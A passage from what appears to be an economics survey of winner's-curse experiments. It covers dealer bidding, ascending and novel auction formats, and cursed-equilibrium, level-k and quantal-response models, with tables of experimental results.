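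The experimenters then had some dealers bid as outsiders in auctions where one bidder, the insider, knew the item's exact value and everyone else knew that an insider was present. This role was unfamiliar to dealers, who are used to knowing more than their customers. When they bid as outsiders, the share of dealers who bid above the break-even level rose by 24 percentage points.

Harrison and List conclude that dealers frequently fall prey to the winner's curse in this role, but other results in their paper soften that conclusion. The dealers still overbid less often than the other visitors, and the amount by which their bids exceeded the break-even level did not increase significantly. Outsiders in a group of four also have to take off 69 percent of ε to break even, compared with 60 percent when there is no insider. A dealer who took off 65 percent both times would therefore count as cursed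 only when an insider was present.

In a separate field experiment, people at the show bid on a sealed pack of 1990 baseball cards that sold for about $10. Dealers bidding against dealers offered $3.10 on average, and other visitors bidding among themselves offered $4.31, a difference that could be due to chance. When one dealer faced three visitors, dealers averaged $3.68 and visitors $5.99, a statistically significant difference. The dealers' lower bids don't establish that they avoided the curse, because nobody knew what was in the packs, and a dealer who can buy them cheaply in bulk has another good reason to bid low.

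Both studies suggest that expertise consists largely of knowing what to allow for in a familiar kind of deal. The dealers' expertise carried over to the laboratory, but years in a business where estimates are uncertain do not guarantee that it will. The evidence for a difference between the two professions is weaker than the evidence for a difference between dealers and visitors, because it depends on a single session with five executives, who had one practice round while the dealers had ten or more. The dealers had also stayed in their trade, so they may have been careful bidders from the start.

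### Second-price and ascending auctions

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so raising a bid slightly matters only when that rival bid is almost the same. At equilibrium, this means that two bidders share the highest signal, x. With Kagel and Levin's signals, the item is then worth x − ε(N − 2)/N on average, and this is the equilibrium bid. If ε is 12, bidders should discount their signals by 6 when there are four bidders and by about 8.57 when there are seven.

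This is a cleaner test because extra rivals are only a reason to bid less, unlike in a first-price auction, where the added competition is also a reason to bid more. Kagel, Levin and Harstad ran such auctions in 1995. Kagel reports that bids did not change with the number of bidders, so changing the price rule had not led people to consider what winning implied.

An ascending auction helps bidders more because they can see when their rivals drop out. Levin, Kagel and Richard tested one in 1996, in which everyone saw the dropout prices and nobody could return. At equilibrium, the bidder with the lowest signal stays in until the price reaches that signal. If all her rivals dropped out at a lower price, her best estimate of the value would be halfway between that price and her own signal, so she would expect to profit from winning.

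When the bidder with the lowest signal leaves, the others learn her signal. Each remaining bidder should then stay in until the price is halfway between that signal and their own. In the earlier example, the item is worth 100 and the bidders' signals are 92.80, 97.60, 102.40 and 107.20. The first bidder leaves at 92.80, the next at 95.20 and the third at 97.60. The winner pays 97.60 and makes 2.40. In a first-price auction with ε = 12, the same winner would bid 95.20 and make 4.80, so at equilibrium the ascending auction is better for the seller.

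The table gives winners' average profits, with the equilibrium figures in brackets. The super-experienced bidders had been in at least two earlier sessions.

| Bidders | ε | First-price | Ascending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, groups of 4 | $6 | −$2.13 ($2.76) | −$0.58 ($1.23) |
| Inexperienced, groups of 4 | $12 | −$1.32 ($5.01) | −$0.78 ($2.25) |
| Inexperienced, groups of 4 | $24 | $1.20 ($9.83) | $0.11 ($1.73) |
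| Inexperienced, groups of 7 | $6 | −$3.85 ($0.99) | −$1.87 ($0.89) |
| Inexperienced, groups of 7 | $12 | −$3.75 ($2.76) | −$1.80 ($1.68) |
| Super-experienced, groups of 4 | $18 | $3.37 ($6.77) | $1.16 ($2.82) |
| Super-experienced, groups of 7 | $18 | $0.76 ($3.86) | $1.01 ($1.01) |

The ascending auction reduced the losses of inexperienced bidders, often by about half, but did not eliminate them. Sellers therefore usually earned less from it, contrary to the theory. With super-experienced bidders in groups of four, sellers earned $2.21 more from the ascending auction, compared with a predicted $3.96. In groups of seven, there was essentially no difference in what sellers earned.

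In the ascending auction, super-experienced bidders in groups of seven earned exactly the equilibrium profit without following the equilibrium rule, which uses only the first departure and the bidder's own signal. They gave weight to the latest departure, as if averaging their own signal with those of everyone who had left. In the example, the bidder with 102.40 would average it with 92.80 and 97.60 and get 97.60, the same answer as the equilibrium rule. Averaging is easy and requires no contingent reasoning. It works here because signals are spread evenly around the value. Kagel notes that nobody knew whether people would keep averaging where it gave a worse answer.

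Watching rivals is also less informative in practice than in theory, because people do not always drop out when they should. When experimenters announced the lowest signal at the start of some further ascending auctions with six inexperienced bidders, the average result rose from a loss of $1.55 to a profit of $1.56, although the difference was only marginally significant. *Bidding in Almost Common Value Auctions* notes that ascending clock auctions come closer to equilibrium than second-price auctions, but that inexperienced bidders suffered from the winner's curse in both.

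### Making it right to bid the signal

Most people bid too close to their signals. In *Can we overcome the Winner's Curse by (behavioral) Auction Design?*, Levin and Reiss (2020) tried to change the payment rule so that bidding one's signal would be correct. In their sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the average of the second-highest and lowest bids.

Suppose that everyone bids their signal in the example above. The price is the average of the second-highest signal, 102.40, and the lowest, 92.80, which is 97.60. The best estimate of the value, given all the signals, is the average of the highest and the lowest, which is 100. This estimate always exceeds the price because it uses the winner's signal in place of the second-highest one. A bidder with a lower signal who bid high enough to win would pay at least the best estimate of the value and make no profit on average. Nobody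 can therefore gain by bidding anything but their signal, even after seeing the others' signals. In theory, the price is the same as in an ascending auction.

Students at Maastricht University tried this rule and a variant in which the winner paid the average of all the bids after the highest was replaced by the second-highest. Under the variant, the price in the example is 98.80. Bidding one's signal is still an equilibrium, but a winner who learned the other signals might regret it. The table gives the results for groups of four.

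| Auction | ε | Winner's average profit | At equilibrium | Bidders going bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | €18 | €1.81 | €2.48 | 27% |
| Average of second-highest and lowest bids | €18 | −€0.17 | €2.96 | 41% |
| Average of all bids, highest replaced | €18 | −€0.31 | €1.16 | 40% |
| Average of all bids, highest replaced | €36 | €2.24 | €2.08 | 28% |

Under the original rule, 13 percent of bids were within €0.90 of the equilibrium, compared with 8 percent in the ascending auction. But most people bid above their signals, and most of them kept doing so throughout the session. Conversations with subjects suggested that they thought a higher bid would improve their chances of winning at little cost, since the price depended on other people's bids. The variant reduced this overbidding.

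When ε was the same as in the ascending auction, winners in the variant lost money on average. Levin and Reiss's conclusion that the variant matches the ascending auction holds only for the last row, where they doubled ε to make the equilibrium profits comparable and also doubled the bidders' starting cash. A seller outside the laboratory can't make bidders' signals less accurate to leave them more profit, a difficulty the paper acknowledges.

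The claim that the new rules beat a first-price auction also needs care. It rests on older American experiments with ε at $6, $12 and $24. The new rules left winners closer to the equilibrium profit, but that profit was also much smaller under them. In the two older experiments, inexperienced winners lost $1.32 and $1.10 at ε = 12 and made $1.20 and $0.25 at ε = 24. The midpoints of these figures suggest an expected loss of about $0.06 or $0.43 at ε = 18, much like the result under the new rules.

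### What the oil leases can add

Professional bidders for oil leases, who had large sums at stake, have a mixed record. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found average losses on tracts with seven or more bidders. In 1988 Hendricks and Porter examined leases next to tracts where a company had already found oil or gas. According to Harrison and List, the companies with neighboring tracts seemed to exploit what they knew, and the bids of the less informed companies were consistent with caution about the winner's curse. If so, the less informed companies bid better as outsiders than the card dealers did. But in a 1992 review of research on lease auctions, the economist Robert Wilson found considerable evidence consistent with a curse in the early sales.

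Lease data alone cannot decide between the two explanations of the losses on crowded tracts, because researchers don't see what each company believed when it bid. An experimenter knows the item's value, every signal and the number of rivals that bidders expected. A researcher studying leases has to estimate the value, usually cannot see the companies' own estimates, and does not know how many rivals they expected.

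Oil companies also get slower feedback than laboratory bidders, who learn the item's value within minutes. Kagel points out that oil company staff may have changed jobs before anyone knows whether a bid was profitable. A geologist at a major oil company told him that when its bidding department began to bid further below the geologists' estimates, the company won very few leases. This left the geologists with nothing to drill, so they raised their estimates.

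## Which models explain the winner's curse?

Saying that bidders ignore what winning implies describes their mistake but doesn't predict how high they will bid or how they will respond to more rivals. Economists have tried to predict both with models of cursed equilibrium, level-k thinking and quantal response. These models were developed for games in general, and they are easiest to compare in a game with only one bidder.

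### The takeover game

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, studied a buyer who makes a single offer for a company. In the version that Thaler reprints, the company's value to its owner depends on an oil exploration project and is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The company is always worth 50 percent more to the buyer. The buyer has to bid without knowing how the project turned out, while the owner will know and is expected to accept any bid that at least matches the company's value to the owner.

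People typically reason that the company is worth 50 on average to its owner and therefore 75 to them, so a bid of 60 should earn about 15. But the owner accepts 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less. Such companies are worth 30 on average to the owner and 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses 15. More generally, the owner accepts a bid of b with probability b/100, and the company is then worth b/2 on average to the owner and 3b/4 to the buyer. The buyer's expected profit is

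(b/100) × (3b/4 − b) = −b²/400.

A bid of 60 loses 9 on average, counting the times when the owner refuses. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is zero.

Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 people without payment and to 66 who had money at stake. In both groups, more than 90 percent made a positive bid and most bid between 50 and 75, though the paid group bid somewhat less. Practice hardly helped. When 69 MBA students played 20 rounds for money and saw the result of each, only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

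### Cursed equilibrium

In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) proposed a model in which people correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on the others' information. A parameter χ, from 0 to 1, measures this mistake. Each player acts as if there is a probability χ that the others follow their average behavior regardless of what they know, and a probability 1 − χ that they respond to their information as they really do. The result is the ordinary equilibrium when χ is 0, and when χ is 1 the player is "fully cursed" and sees no connection between what others do and what they know.

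A cursed buyer in the takeover game knows that the owner will accept a bid of b with probability b/100. If fully cursed, the buyer also thinks that a company whose owner accepts is just an average company, worth 75. The correct figure is 3b/4. A partly cursed buyer takes a weighted average of the two and expects to earn

(b/100) × [75χ + (1 − χ)(3b/4) − b].

Setting the derivative to zero gives 75χ = b(1 + 3χ)/2, so the cursed bid is

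b = 150χ/(1 + 3χ).

The buyer bids 0 when χ = 0, 30 when χ = 0.5 and 37.5 when χ = 1. The fully cursed buyer (χ = 1) expects to earn about 14 but loses about 3.50 on average.

The cursed equilibrium model correctly predicts positive bids, but actual bids are much higher than it predicts. Eyster and Rabin report that bids averaged 57 at the start of a 20-round experiment and 55 by the end. Even a fully cursed buyer would see that 60 is too much, since they would expect to earn only 9 from it. People who bid 60 must be making another mistake too, perhaps looking for a price that seems profitable without asking whether a lower one would be better.

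Better evidence for cursedness comes from a 1994 experiment in which Charles Holt and Roger Sherman changed the range of possible values but still made the company worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the seller.

| Value to the owner | Equilibrium bid | Fully cursed bid | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 1.5 to 6 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

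In the last row, people bid too little. A bid of 1 would buy every company at a profit on average, but a cursed buyer overlooks that a higher bid attracts better companies. An urge to win can't explain the low bids, because it would raise bids in every row. But in the last two rows, the average bid is again further from equilibrium than full cursedness can explain.

A similar pattern appears in two-bidder second-price auctions that Christopher Avery and John Kagel ran in 1997. The item's value was the sum of the bidders' two signals, each between 1 and 4. At equilibrium, a bidder with signal x assumes that a rival who bids the same amount has the same signal, and so bids 2x. A fully cursed bidder adds the rival's average signal and bids x + 2.5, which is too high for low signals and too low for high ones. The best-fitting line was x + 2.95 for inexperienced subjects' bids and 1.31x + 2.02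 for experienced subjects' bids. Eyster and Rabin estimate χ at 0.63 for the experienced group. They acknowledge that subjects may instead have preferred bids near the middle of the range, which would produce a similar pattern.

### Why more bidders make the curse worse

In Kagel and Levin's first-price auctions, the equilibrium bid is about ε below the signal, and this discount has two parts. One part, ε(N − 2)/N, corrects for the overestimate that winning implies. The other, 2ε/N, is the bidder's profit margin. When ε is 12, the correction and the margin are both 6 with four bidders. With seven bidders, the correction rises to 8.57 and the margin falls to 3.43.

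Cursed bidders choose the right margin but make only a fraction 1 − χ of the correction. They bid more when they face more rivals, because they respond fully to the competition but only partly to the larger overestimate that winning implies. With χ = 0.5, they bid 9 below their signals in a group of four and make an average profit of 1.80 when they win. In a group of seven, they bid 7.71 below and lose an average of 1.29 when they win. In this design, winners lose money on average if χ is above 0.8 with four bidders, or above 0.35 with seven.

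The same degree of cursedness can produce profits in small groups and losses in large ones, much as in the 1986 experiment. Eyster and Rabin estimated χ from that experiment's data and got averages of 0.51, 0.41, 0.64 and 0.54 for groups of four, five, six and seven. There is no sign that people became more cursed as the groups grew. The model fails for groups of three, where the estimate of 1.63 is outside the permitted range. Those subjects bid more than even a fully cursed bidder would, but still made money.

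The estimates of χ may also reflect other causes of high bids. People bid above equilibrium even in first-price auctions with private values, where nobody needs to correct for what winning implies about the item's value and cursed equilibrium is the same as ordinary equilibrium.

### Level-k thinking

The cursed equilibrium model assumes that bidders know how much their rivals are likely to bid, which is a strong assumption for people in their first auction. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, instead assume that people start with a crude guess about their rivals and reason from it for one or two steps.

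Level-k models start with a level 0, or L0, bidder, who doesn't think strategically. Crawford and Iriberri consider two versions, one who bids at random and one who bids the value their own signal suggests. An L1 bidder assumes that rivals are L0 and makes the best reply to them, an L2 bidder makes the best reply to L1 bidders, and so on. Few people have to bid like an L0 bidder, because L0 mainly describes what others assume about their rivals.

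Take the random version with ε = 12. An L1 bidder with signal x thinks that rivals' bids are random and therefore contain no information about the item. Beating them is no bad news, so the item still seems to be worth x on average. The only question is how large a margin to take. Suppose each rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from x − 24 to x + 24, the range in which rivals' signals could lie. A bid of x − d then beats one rival with probability (24 − d)/48, and the L1 bidder maximizes

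d × [(24 − d)/48]^(N − 1).

The best d is 24/N, which is 6 with four bidders and 3.43 with seven. The L1 bidder makes the same bid as a fully cursed bidder, but because of a different mistake.

An L2 bidder thinks that rivals are L1 bidders, whose bids do depend on their signals. Since these rivals bid high, beating them implies that their signals were low, which is a reason to bid less than at equilibrium. But these rivals are also harder to beat, which is a reason to bid more. In this auction the two effects cancel out, and the L2 bidder bids the equilibrium amount, x − 12. An L1 bidder who thinks that rivals bid their signals also bids x − 12.

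| Bid with ε = 12 | 4 bidders | 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even | x − 7.20 | x − 9.00 |
| Equilibrium | x − 12 | x − 12 |
| Cursed, χ = 0.5 | x − 9 | x − 7.71 |
| Fully cursed | x − 6 | x − 3.43 |
| L1 (random L0) | x − 6 | x − 3.43 |
| L2 (random L0) | x − 12 | x − 12 |

The level-k model also predicts that average bids rise with the number of rivals, because L1 bidders raise their bids and L2 bidders keep theirs the same. The second-price version separates the types better. With four bidders, the equilibrium bid is x − 6, an L1 bidder bids x, and an L2 bidder overcorrects and bids x − 8. In larger groups, the L1 bid stays at x, while all the others in the table except full cursedness predict lower bids. Bids in the 1995 second-price experiment did not change with the number of bidders, which fits L1 and fully cursed bidders best.

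Crawford and Iriberri fitted both models to the first five bids of inexperienced subjects. In the first-price auctions, they classified 59 percent of 51 subjects as L1 bidders of the kind in the table. Another 38 percent belonged to types that all bid about x − ε, so these types are hard to distinguish from the data. Cursed equilibrium, with a separate χ for each person, fitted the first-price bids slightly better, mainly because some people bid between the two amounts. Level-k fitted better in both sets of second-price auctions.

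The level-k model's weakness is that its predictions depend on how L0 bidders are assumed to bid. L1 bidders overbid in these auctions if L0 bidders bid at random, but not if L0 bidders bid their signals. The model is also meant to describe people's first few auctions. Kagel and Levin's subjects saw everyone's bids and signals after each round, so it is unlikely that the experienced ones still thought their rivals were bidding at random.

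In the takeover game, the buyer is told how the owner will respond and doesn't need to guess, so level-k can explain a positive bid only if the buyer ignores this information.

### Quantal response

A quantal response is a noisy best reply. People make profitable choices more often than unprofitable ones, but they don't always make the best choice. In the usual version, the probability of a bid is proportional to

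exp(λ × expected profit).

When λ is zero, all bids are equally likely, and as λ rises, people make fewer costly errors. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this idea into an equilibrium in which everyone also allows for the noise in everyone else's choices.

Noise can explain why some people bid above zero in the takeover game, but not why most bid between 50 and 75. The expected loss grows with the bid, from 0.25 at a bid of 10 to 9 at a bid of 60, so for any λ above zero, a bid of 10 should be more common than a bid of 60.

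The model also has difficulty explaining bids in larger auctions. Suppose that ε is 12 and the rivals bid at equilibrium. Bidding 6 too high costs a bidder an average of 0.77 per auction with four bidders and 0.75 with seven. Bidding 6 too low costs only 0.44 with four and 0.27 with seven. Bidders should therefore tend to err by bidding too low, especially in large groups, but real bidders raised their bids when they faced more rivals. This calculation is a first approximation to the full equilibrium, in which the rivals make errors too. Noise could still account for some of the losses, because the winner is often the person with the largest upward error, and that error is likely to be larger in a larger group.

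Eyster and Rabin regard quantal response as a complement to cursedness, since people also make random errors. Turocy and Cason (2015) tried combining the two in *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*. They had 192 students bid in pairs for items whose value was a weighted average of the bidder's own signal and the rival's. The weight on the rival's signal was zero, a quarter or a half. In the ordinary equilibrium, bids are the same in all three cases, while cursed bidders with low signals should bid more as the weight rises.

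Bids changed with the weight, which gives cursed equilibrium some support. But the seller earned most when the weight was a quarter, which neither ordinary nor cursed equilibrium predicts. To explain this, Turocy and Cason had to assume that bidders also gave too little weight to the cost of bidding higher. They estimated that more than half of the bidders were either fully cursed or not cursed at all. An average χ of about 0.5 may therefore describe a mixture of people who miss the winner's curse and people who understand it, with few in between.

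### Games in which people see what others do

Cursed equilibrium predicts that sellers earn more from ascending auctions than from first-price auctions, but in experiments with inexperienced bidders, sellers usually earned less. Eyster and Rabin suspected that people learn more from a rival's action when they have seen it, a difference their model does not allow for.

In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Cohen and Li (2022) change the model so that people neglect the information in events they only imagine but learn from events they observe. They illustrate the difference with a trade between two people, which has three equally likely states and takes place only if both accept.

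| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader's gain | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Second trader's gain | −3 | −1 | 3 |

The first trader knows whether the state is 3, and the second knows whether it is 1. The first trader accepts unless the state is 3. Suppose the second trader learns that the state is 2 or 3. The trade can then happen only in state 2, where the second trader loses 1, so they should decline.

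When both traders decide at the same time, a fully cursed second trader knows that the first accepts half the time but thinks acceptance is equally likely in either state. The trade then seems to offer an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 3, so the second trader accepts. If the first trader instead moves first and the second sees them accept, the second trader in Cohen and Li's model realizes that the state must be 2 and declines. In the original model, the order of moves makes no difference and the trade still happens in state 2.

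*Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) presents another extension of the original model, in which people are slow to learn about others even from actions they observe. If χ is at least 0.5, the second trader can accept whether or not they have seen the first trader's decision. If χ is lower, they decline in both cases.

The ascending auctions provide some support for both ideas, since watching rivals drop out reduced inexperienced bidders' losses but did not eliminate them.

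### A mistake about people or about the problem

Cursed equilibrium assumes that people predict others' bids correctly but keep making a mistake that loses them money. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because the experience people need to learn how others bid should also show them that they are losing money. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) keep the mistake but drop the requirement that people predict others' behavior correctly. People need only expect others to choose sensibly, given that others may make the same mistake. With a further assumption that rules out reckless play, this predicts the direction of Holt and Sherman's results, because the buyer needs to know only that the owner will accept a profitable offer.

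Cohen and Li also interpret the mistake differently. Eyster and Rabin's formula describes bidders who falsely believe that others act without using their information, although Eyster and Rabin say the real failure is not thinking about how others use it. For Cohen and Li, cursed bidders can know that a rival with a high signal will bid high, but they forget that the rival's signal is also evidence of what the item is worth to them. In effect, they treat a common-value auction as one with private values.

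Cursedness and level-k differ most in whether people who correctly predict what others will do also draw the right conclusion from it. In the trading game, an L2 trader and a fully cursed trader both predict when the first trader will accept, but only the L2 trader sees what this implies and declines. Similarly, an L1 bidder would bid correctly if told how their rivals bid, but a cursed bidder would not. One way to tell the two models apart is to remove the other people. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) does this by turning the takeover game into a problem for one person. That version has no owner, so a buyer who still bids too much can't be misjudging one.

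## Is the winner's curse a failure of beliefs or of reasoning?

In their original form, cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking both explain the winner's curse as the result of false beliefs about how rivals bid, and assume that people choose the best bid given what they believe. The alternative explanation is a failure of contingent reasoning, in which a bidder may know how rivals bid but never considers what the item would be worth if they won. Experimenters have tried to separate the two explanations by telling people how their rival will bid, or by removing the rivals altogether. If false beliefs cause the overbidding, either change should reduce or eliminate it.

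### A takeover game without an owner

In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Gary Charness and Dan Levin replaced the owner of the company with a deck of cards. Each participant saw 100 cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. The computer turned the cards face down and shuffled them, and the participant bid and picked one. As in the takeover game, a participant who bid at least the card's value bought the card and received one and a half times that value, so the best bid was still zero.

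The participants were 388 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who each played 60 rounds with this deck or a variant of it. With the 100 cards, the average bid was between 29 and 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the games. Only 8 to 40 percent of bids were zero.

Some people may have bid more than zero because bidding zero for 30 rounds is dull. Charness and Levin therefore also used a deck with values from 20 to 119, for which the best bid is 40. That bid buys cards worth 30 on average, which pay 45, for a profit of 5. More than 80 percent of bids were higher than 40. The average was 63 with short instructions and 68 with longer ones that included more worked examples. If a company's owner had taken the place of the deck, a fully cursed buyer would have bid 62.50. The average bids were close to this, but cursed bids are usually explained by a false belief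 about another person, and this game has no other person.

A simpler deck had 50 cards worth 0 and 50 worth 99. Bids between these values buy only the worthless cards, and most people saw this. More than 80 percent of bids were 0, 99 or 100. But a bid of 99 also loses money on average. It buys whatever card the participant picks, so it gains 49.50 or loses 99 with equal probability, for an average loss of 24.75. Only 30 to 59 percent of bids were 0.

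A fully cursed bidder would bid zero for these cards, not 99. Forgetting that winning is bad news doesn't explain a bid of 99 either, because that bid always wins, so winning reveals nothing about the card's value. People who made it paid 99 for a card that pays 74.25 on average. Perhaps they pictured the good card and overlooked that the same bid also buys the worthless one. That would still be a failure to work through the contingencies, but a more basic one than the mistake usually blamed for the winner's curse.

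They might also have enjoyed the gamble. To test this, Charness and Levin offered 86 other people a choice of four lotteries with the same payoffs as four possible bids. The table compares their choices with the bids for the cards.

| Card values | Best bid | Share of bids at the best bid | Share choosing the matching lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 99 | 0 | 30–59% | 85% |
| 20 or 119 | 20 | 49–58% | 75% |

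Most people evidently didn't want the gamble once they saw its possible gains and losses written out. The comparison isn't exact, since they chose a lottery only once, while the card players bid 30 times and could have varied their bids out of boredom. But in the version with values of 20 and 119, the best bid buys a card half the time, so boredom is a weaker explanation there.

Longer instructions had mixed effects. With the original 100 cards, they raised the share of zero bids by 18 or 19 percentage points. Charness and Levin take this as a sign that help with contingent reasoning works. But when the cards ran from 20 to 119, people who had received the longer instructions bid higher than the others, and 88 percent of their bids were too high, compared with 83 percent of the others' bids.

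Average bids hardly changed with practice. Participants tended to raise their bids after failing to buy a card and to lower them after buying one, even at a profit, and these changes roughly balanced out. When the cards ran from 20 to 119, 43 percent lowered their bid after a profit and only 16 percent raised it.

### Bidding against oneself

Charness and Levin never ran their game with a human owner, so they could not tell whether false beliefs make the curse worse. People may also think differently when they face another person. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) raised both objections in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?* and tested beliefs in a second-price auction between two people.

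Each bidder received a whole number from 0 to 10 as a signal, and the item was worth the higher of the two signals. Bidding below one's signal is a mistake because the item is worth at least that much and a lower bid doesn't reduce the price. If the rival avoids this mistake, bidding above one's signal can't help either. The higher bid changes the outcome only when the rival bids more than the bidder's signal. Since the rival's bid is also at least the rival's own signal, the winner would then pay at least what the item is worth. Both bidders should therefore bid their signals.

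Cursed bidders will bid more. A fully cursed bidder with a signal of 2 would bid 5.27, the item's average value given that signal, and so would an L1 bidder who expects the rival to bid at random.

Subjects first played 11 auctions against other people, one with each possible signal, without learning any results. They then played 11 more against a computer that copied their own earlier bids. People who had overbid in the first part now faced an overbidder, so they should have bid less. Ivanov and colleagues classified people as overbidders if they bid more than their signal, but no more than 10, in at least 6 of the 11 auctions. They ignored differences of up to 0.25. In one treatment, subjects could see their earlier bids on the screen, and in another, they could not bid below their signal.

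| Treatment | Subjects | Overbidders in the first part | Still overbidders in the second part | Switched to bidding their signal or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 25 | 14 | 6 |
| Earlier bids shown | 46 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| No bids below the signal | 26 | 19 | 14 | 3 |

Across the three treatments, 61 percent of the overbidders kept overbidding and only 21 percent fully corrected their bids. In the standard treatment, those who kept overbidding did not lower their typical bids, and only 23 percent of their second-part bids were best replies to their own earlier bids. Showing subjects their earlier bids did not help them bid better.

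The rule against low bids tested beliefs in another way. Bidding above one's signal can be profitable only if the rival might bid below theirs, and everybody knew the rule prevented this. Yet 61 percent of bids in the first part were too high, compared with 43 percent in the other treatments. Part of this increase is mechanical, because people who would have bid too low had to do something else. The average size of the overbids was almost the same as in the other treatments.

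Ivanov and colleagues concluded that the results cast serious doubt on explanations based on beliefs, but they left open three possibilities. People might follow a fixed rule of thumb that merely resembles a response to false beliefs, or they might miss the link between bids and signals as often in their own bids as in other people's. Cursed equilibrium could also describe people who know how others bid but fail to draw the right conclusion from winning, which is a failure of reasoning rather than beliefs.

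### How much of the result survives

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A Comment on "Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?"*, objected that the conclusion rests on a misuse of the theory and that belief-based models are compatible with some of the observations. Using a broader definition of overbidders, they found that this group clearly overbid at only 4 of the 11 signals in the second part.

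An L1 bidder, for example, never bids less than 5 in the first part of the experiment, even with a signal of 0. In the second part, if this bidder has a signal of 2, any bid below 5 is certain to lose to the computer, so the bidder pays nothing. A bid of 4 is therefore a best reply, but Ivanov and colleagues would count it as overbidding.

Harmless overbids can't explain all the overbidding, however, because the persistent overbidders gave up money. If our L1 bidder repeats the old bid of 5.27, it sometimes beats the computer's bids of 5.00 and 5.09 and wins an item worth 2. Repeating all 11 bids would cost about 3 units of expected profit in total, at 50 cents a unit. On average, the persistent overbidders gave up between 5.4 and 6.6 units in the second part, depending on the treatment.

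Another reply starts from the small size of these losses. In *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) point out that a bidder loses nothing by overbidding against a rival who bids their own signal. The winner pays the rival's signal, which is never more than the item is worth, so a bid of a million dollars does as well as the equilibrium bid. Even bidders who are only slightly careless should therefore overbid often. Those who bid their signals in the first part also have no reason to avoid overbidding in the second, since they now know that their rival bids their own signal.

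Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 46 students at the California Institute of Technology, using the version that showed people their earlier bids. They estimated from the first part how carefully each person responded to differences in profit, and used this to forecast bids in the second part. The forecasts followed the general pattern of the median bids but were somewhat too high. Both the real and the forecast bids were far above the signal when it was low and close to it when it was high. Neither set of bids fell from the first part to the second.

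This reply defends a weaker belief account than the one Ivanov and colleagues attacked. Camerer and colleagues themselves say that every model in which people always choose the best bid given their beliefs fails badly. For 36 of their 46 subjects, the noisy forecast fitted the second part much better than an almost perfect best reply to the subject's own earlier bids. The same was true of most subjects in the 2010 experiment.

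The experiment also provides little evidence about which beliefs people hold. Adding cursed or level-k beliefs improved the fit, but for 31 of the 46 people no version of the model was significantly better than both of the others. The estimated degree of cursedness was 0.2 at Caltech and 0.5 in the 2010 data. Camerer and colleagues also assumed that cursed bidders would stay cursed against a copy of themselves, which Ivanov and colleagues had described as one way to defend the cursedness explanation. Under this assumption, cursedness is a failure to use information that the bidder already has.

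The 2010 experiment is therefore still good evidence that most people don't respond accurately to how a rival bids, even when the rival's bids are their own. It is weaker evidence that a failure of contingent reasoning is the cause, because carelessness could produce much of the same behavior in a game where overbidding loses so little money. Some subjects may also have misunderstood the game, since 27 percent of those in the two main treatments bid 100 or more at least once for an item worth at most 10. The treatment without low bids is the hardest to reconcile with false beliefs, but it consisted of one session with 26 people.

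### Imagining an event and seeing it happen

If people overpay because they don't imagine winning, they should do better when they don't have to imagine it. Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa tested a similar idea in 2014 with a vote instead of an auction. *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning* (Levin, Peck and Ivanov, 2015) describes the design. The computer draws a red or a blue ball, and a subject votes on its color together with two computer voters whose votes depend on the color. If the ball is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes red or blue at random. The subject earns money if the majority is right.

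In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, a subject and several computers vote on the color of a ball. The subject's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they can disagree only when the ball is blue. The subject should therefore vote blue, even if most balls are red. When everyone votes at once, the subject has to imagine the computers disagreeing and then infer that the ball is blue. In another treatment, the subject votes last and knows that the computers have disagreed, so only the inference remains. Subjects had trouble making this inference when they had to imagine the disagreement, but much less when it had already happened. False beliefs about the other voters are an unlikely explanation, since the subjects knew how the computers would vote.

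Moser applied the idea to common-value auctions by making winning less hypothetical for bidders. The results suggest that mistakes in hypothetical thinking explain a substantial part of the winner's curse.

People may find it hard to imagine an event partly because it might not happen. In 2019 Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Vespa removed the uncertainty from a one-person takeover game but kept the contingencies. With Charness and Levin's simpler cards, the bidder would make one bid that applies to both a card worth 0 and a card worth 99, instead of to one card drawn at random. The bidder would still have to work out the result of the bid for each card, but both results would be certain to occur. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* lists this among several studies in which uncertainty seems to be a crucial obstacle to contingent reasoning.

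Levin and colleagues looked for the same obstacle in a Dutch auction. They used Kagel and Levin's signals with six bidders and, in nearly all sessions, ε = 24. One group bid in an ordinary Dutch auction. A second group bid in a silent version, where everyone chose a stopping price without knowing whether others had already stopped. A third group submitted sealed bids. Ordinary equilibrium, cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking all predict the same bids in the three formats. But the ordinary Dutch auction is the only one where a bidder about to stop the clock knows that they are about to win and that nobody else has yet been willing to pay as much.

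| Auction | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|
| Dutch, bidders see when someone stops the clock | −2.38 |
| Dutch, silent | −7.04 |
| Sealed bids | −5.74 |

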